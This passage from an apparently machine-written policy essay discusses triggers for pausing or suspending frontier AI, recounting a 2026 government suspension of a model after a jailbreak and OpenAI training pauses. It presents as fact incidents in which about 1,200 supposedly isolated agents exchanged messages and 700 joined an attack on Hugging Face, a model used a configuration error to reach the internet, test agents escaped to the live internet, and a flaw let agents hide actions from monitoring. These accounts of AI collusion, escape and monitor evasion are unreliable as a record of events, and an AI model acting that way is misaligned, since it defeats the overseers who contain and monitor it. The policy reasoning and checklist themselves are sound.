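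If Sacks was right, speed was essential, and losing service for a few weeks was far less harmful than the serious attack it would prevent. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have used another model, so the suspension would have prevented almost no harm. L would then be close to zero, and no probability could have justified the suspension. The American and British governments, the two that had examined Fable 5 before its release, had relevant experience, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, but nobody independent ruled on the dispute.

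The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. The department had used the same rules to block chip sales to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

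It was also unclear what would end the suspension. According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reconsider and described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a condition that no other developer could test for.

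An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust abroad that lasted after the models became available again, with competitors such as Japan's Sakana advertising models free of the risk of export controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that all software has vulnerabilities, so a government that acts on any single one could switch off any model. A trigger based on a single vulnerability would therefore apply to every model and couldn't identify the dangerous ones.

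Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, noting that no agreed framework existed. If such a scale had existed earlier, the department could have named the level that justified a suspension. It could also have started with a narrower remedy, such as limiting access to vetted customers. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory review agency with emergency powers designed for this purpose. That would preserve the speed of the government's response, which is the best argument for what it did, and give developers a standard they could meet.

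### The pauses after the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of an incident acting as a trigger. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a cyber test had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

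In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Press accounts of these pauses mention no rule that required them, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring, and resumed on 1 October. This was at least better than waiting a fixed number of days, because it tested the safeguards that had failed.

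But outsiders could not confirm that the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

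The incident also shows why the wording of an incident trigger matters. The attack did too little tangible damage to meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, but it would have immediately triggered a rule covering any case in which agents leave their test environment and attack an outside system. Since the July incident, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that such a rule would also need severity levels.

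| | Trigger stated beforehand? | Who judged it? | How did the move end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Yes, though with an exit clause | Anthropic | The company withdrew the pledge before pausing |
| Fable 5 suspension | No | Commerce Department, after a report from a company | Negotiation, without published conditions |
| OpenAI's pauses | No rule reported | OpenAI | The company's own tests and repairs, which outsiders had not verified |

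### Stepping back down

A stage may be unnecessary because the original test was faulty, safeguards have improved, or society has become better at defending itself. Officials can use the same rule to decide whether to keep the duties, but with different costs. Suppose developers spent $0.5 billion of the $2 billion in the first example on setting up the stage. Once they have spent that money, keeping unnecessary duties for another year wastes $1.5 billion, and the bar falls from 10 per cent to 1.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 8 per cent.

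A scheme should therefore require somewhat stronger evidence of safety to end a stricter stage than it would have required to avoid starting one. This also stops the duties from switching on and off whenever a test result moves by a point.

Emergency measures also need an end date. A suspension could lapse after 30 days unless the authority publishes its evidence and a court or independent panel agrees to extend it. For permanent powers, Mehta recommends sunset clauses, under which the law expires unless the legislature periodically renews it. A sunset clause can end a duty while the danger remains, so the legislature should have a fresh assessment before it votes.

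### A checklist for writing a trigger

1. **Costs.** State what a needless move and a late move would cost for each duty, and publish the resulting probability bar.
2. **Measurement.** Name the test, its version, the success rate, and the money and time testers must spend on bringing out the model's abilities.
3. **Unclear results.** Say whether the duty begins when testers find the capability or when they cannot rule it out.
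4. **Judge.** Give the decision to someone who neither pays for the duty nor gains from it, with full access to the evidence and a deadline.
5. **Preparation.** Calculate the lower reading at which work must start, using the full lead time and the fastest plausible doubling time.
6. **Incidents.** List the events that open the stage or force a review, even if nobody is hurt and the model is below the compute line.
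7. **Response.** Match the remedy to the finding, and allow a temporary, narrow measure while better evidence arrives.
8. **Changes.** Require written reasons and public notice before anyone alters the trigger, and bar the companies it covers from doing so themselves.
9. **Stepping down.** Specify the result that ends the duty, who verifies it, and the date on which the duty lapses if nobody renews it.
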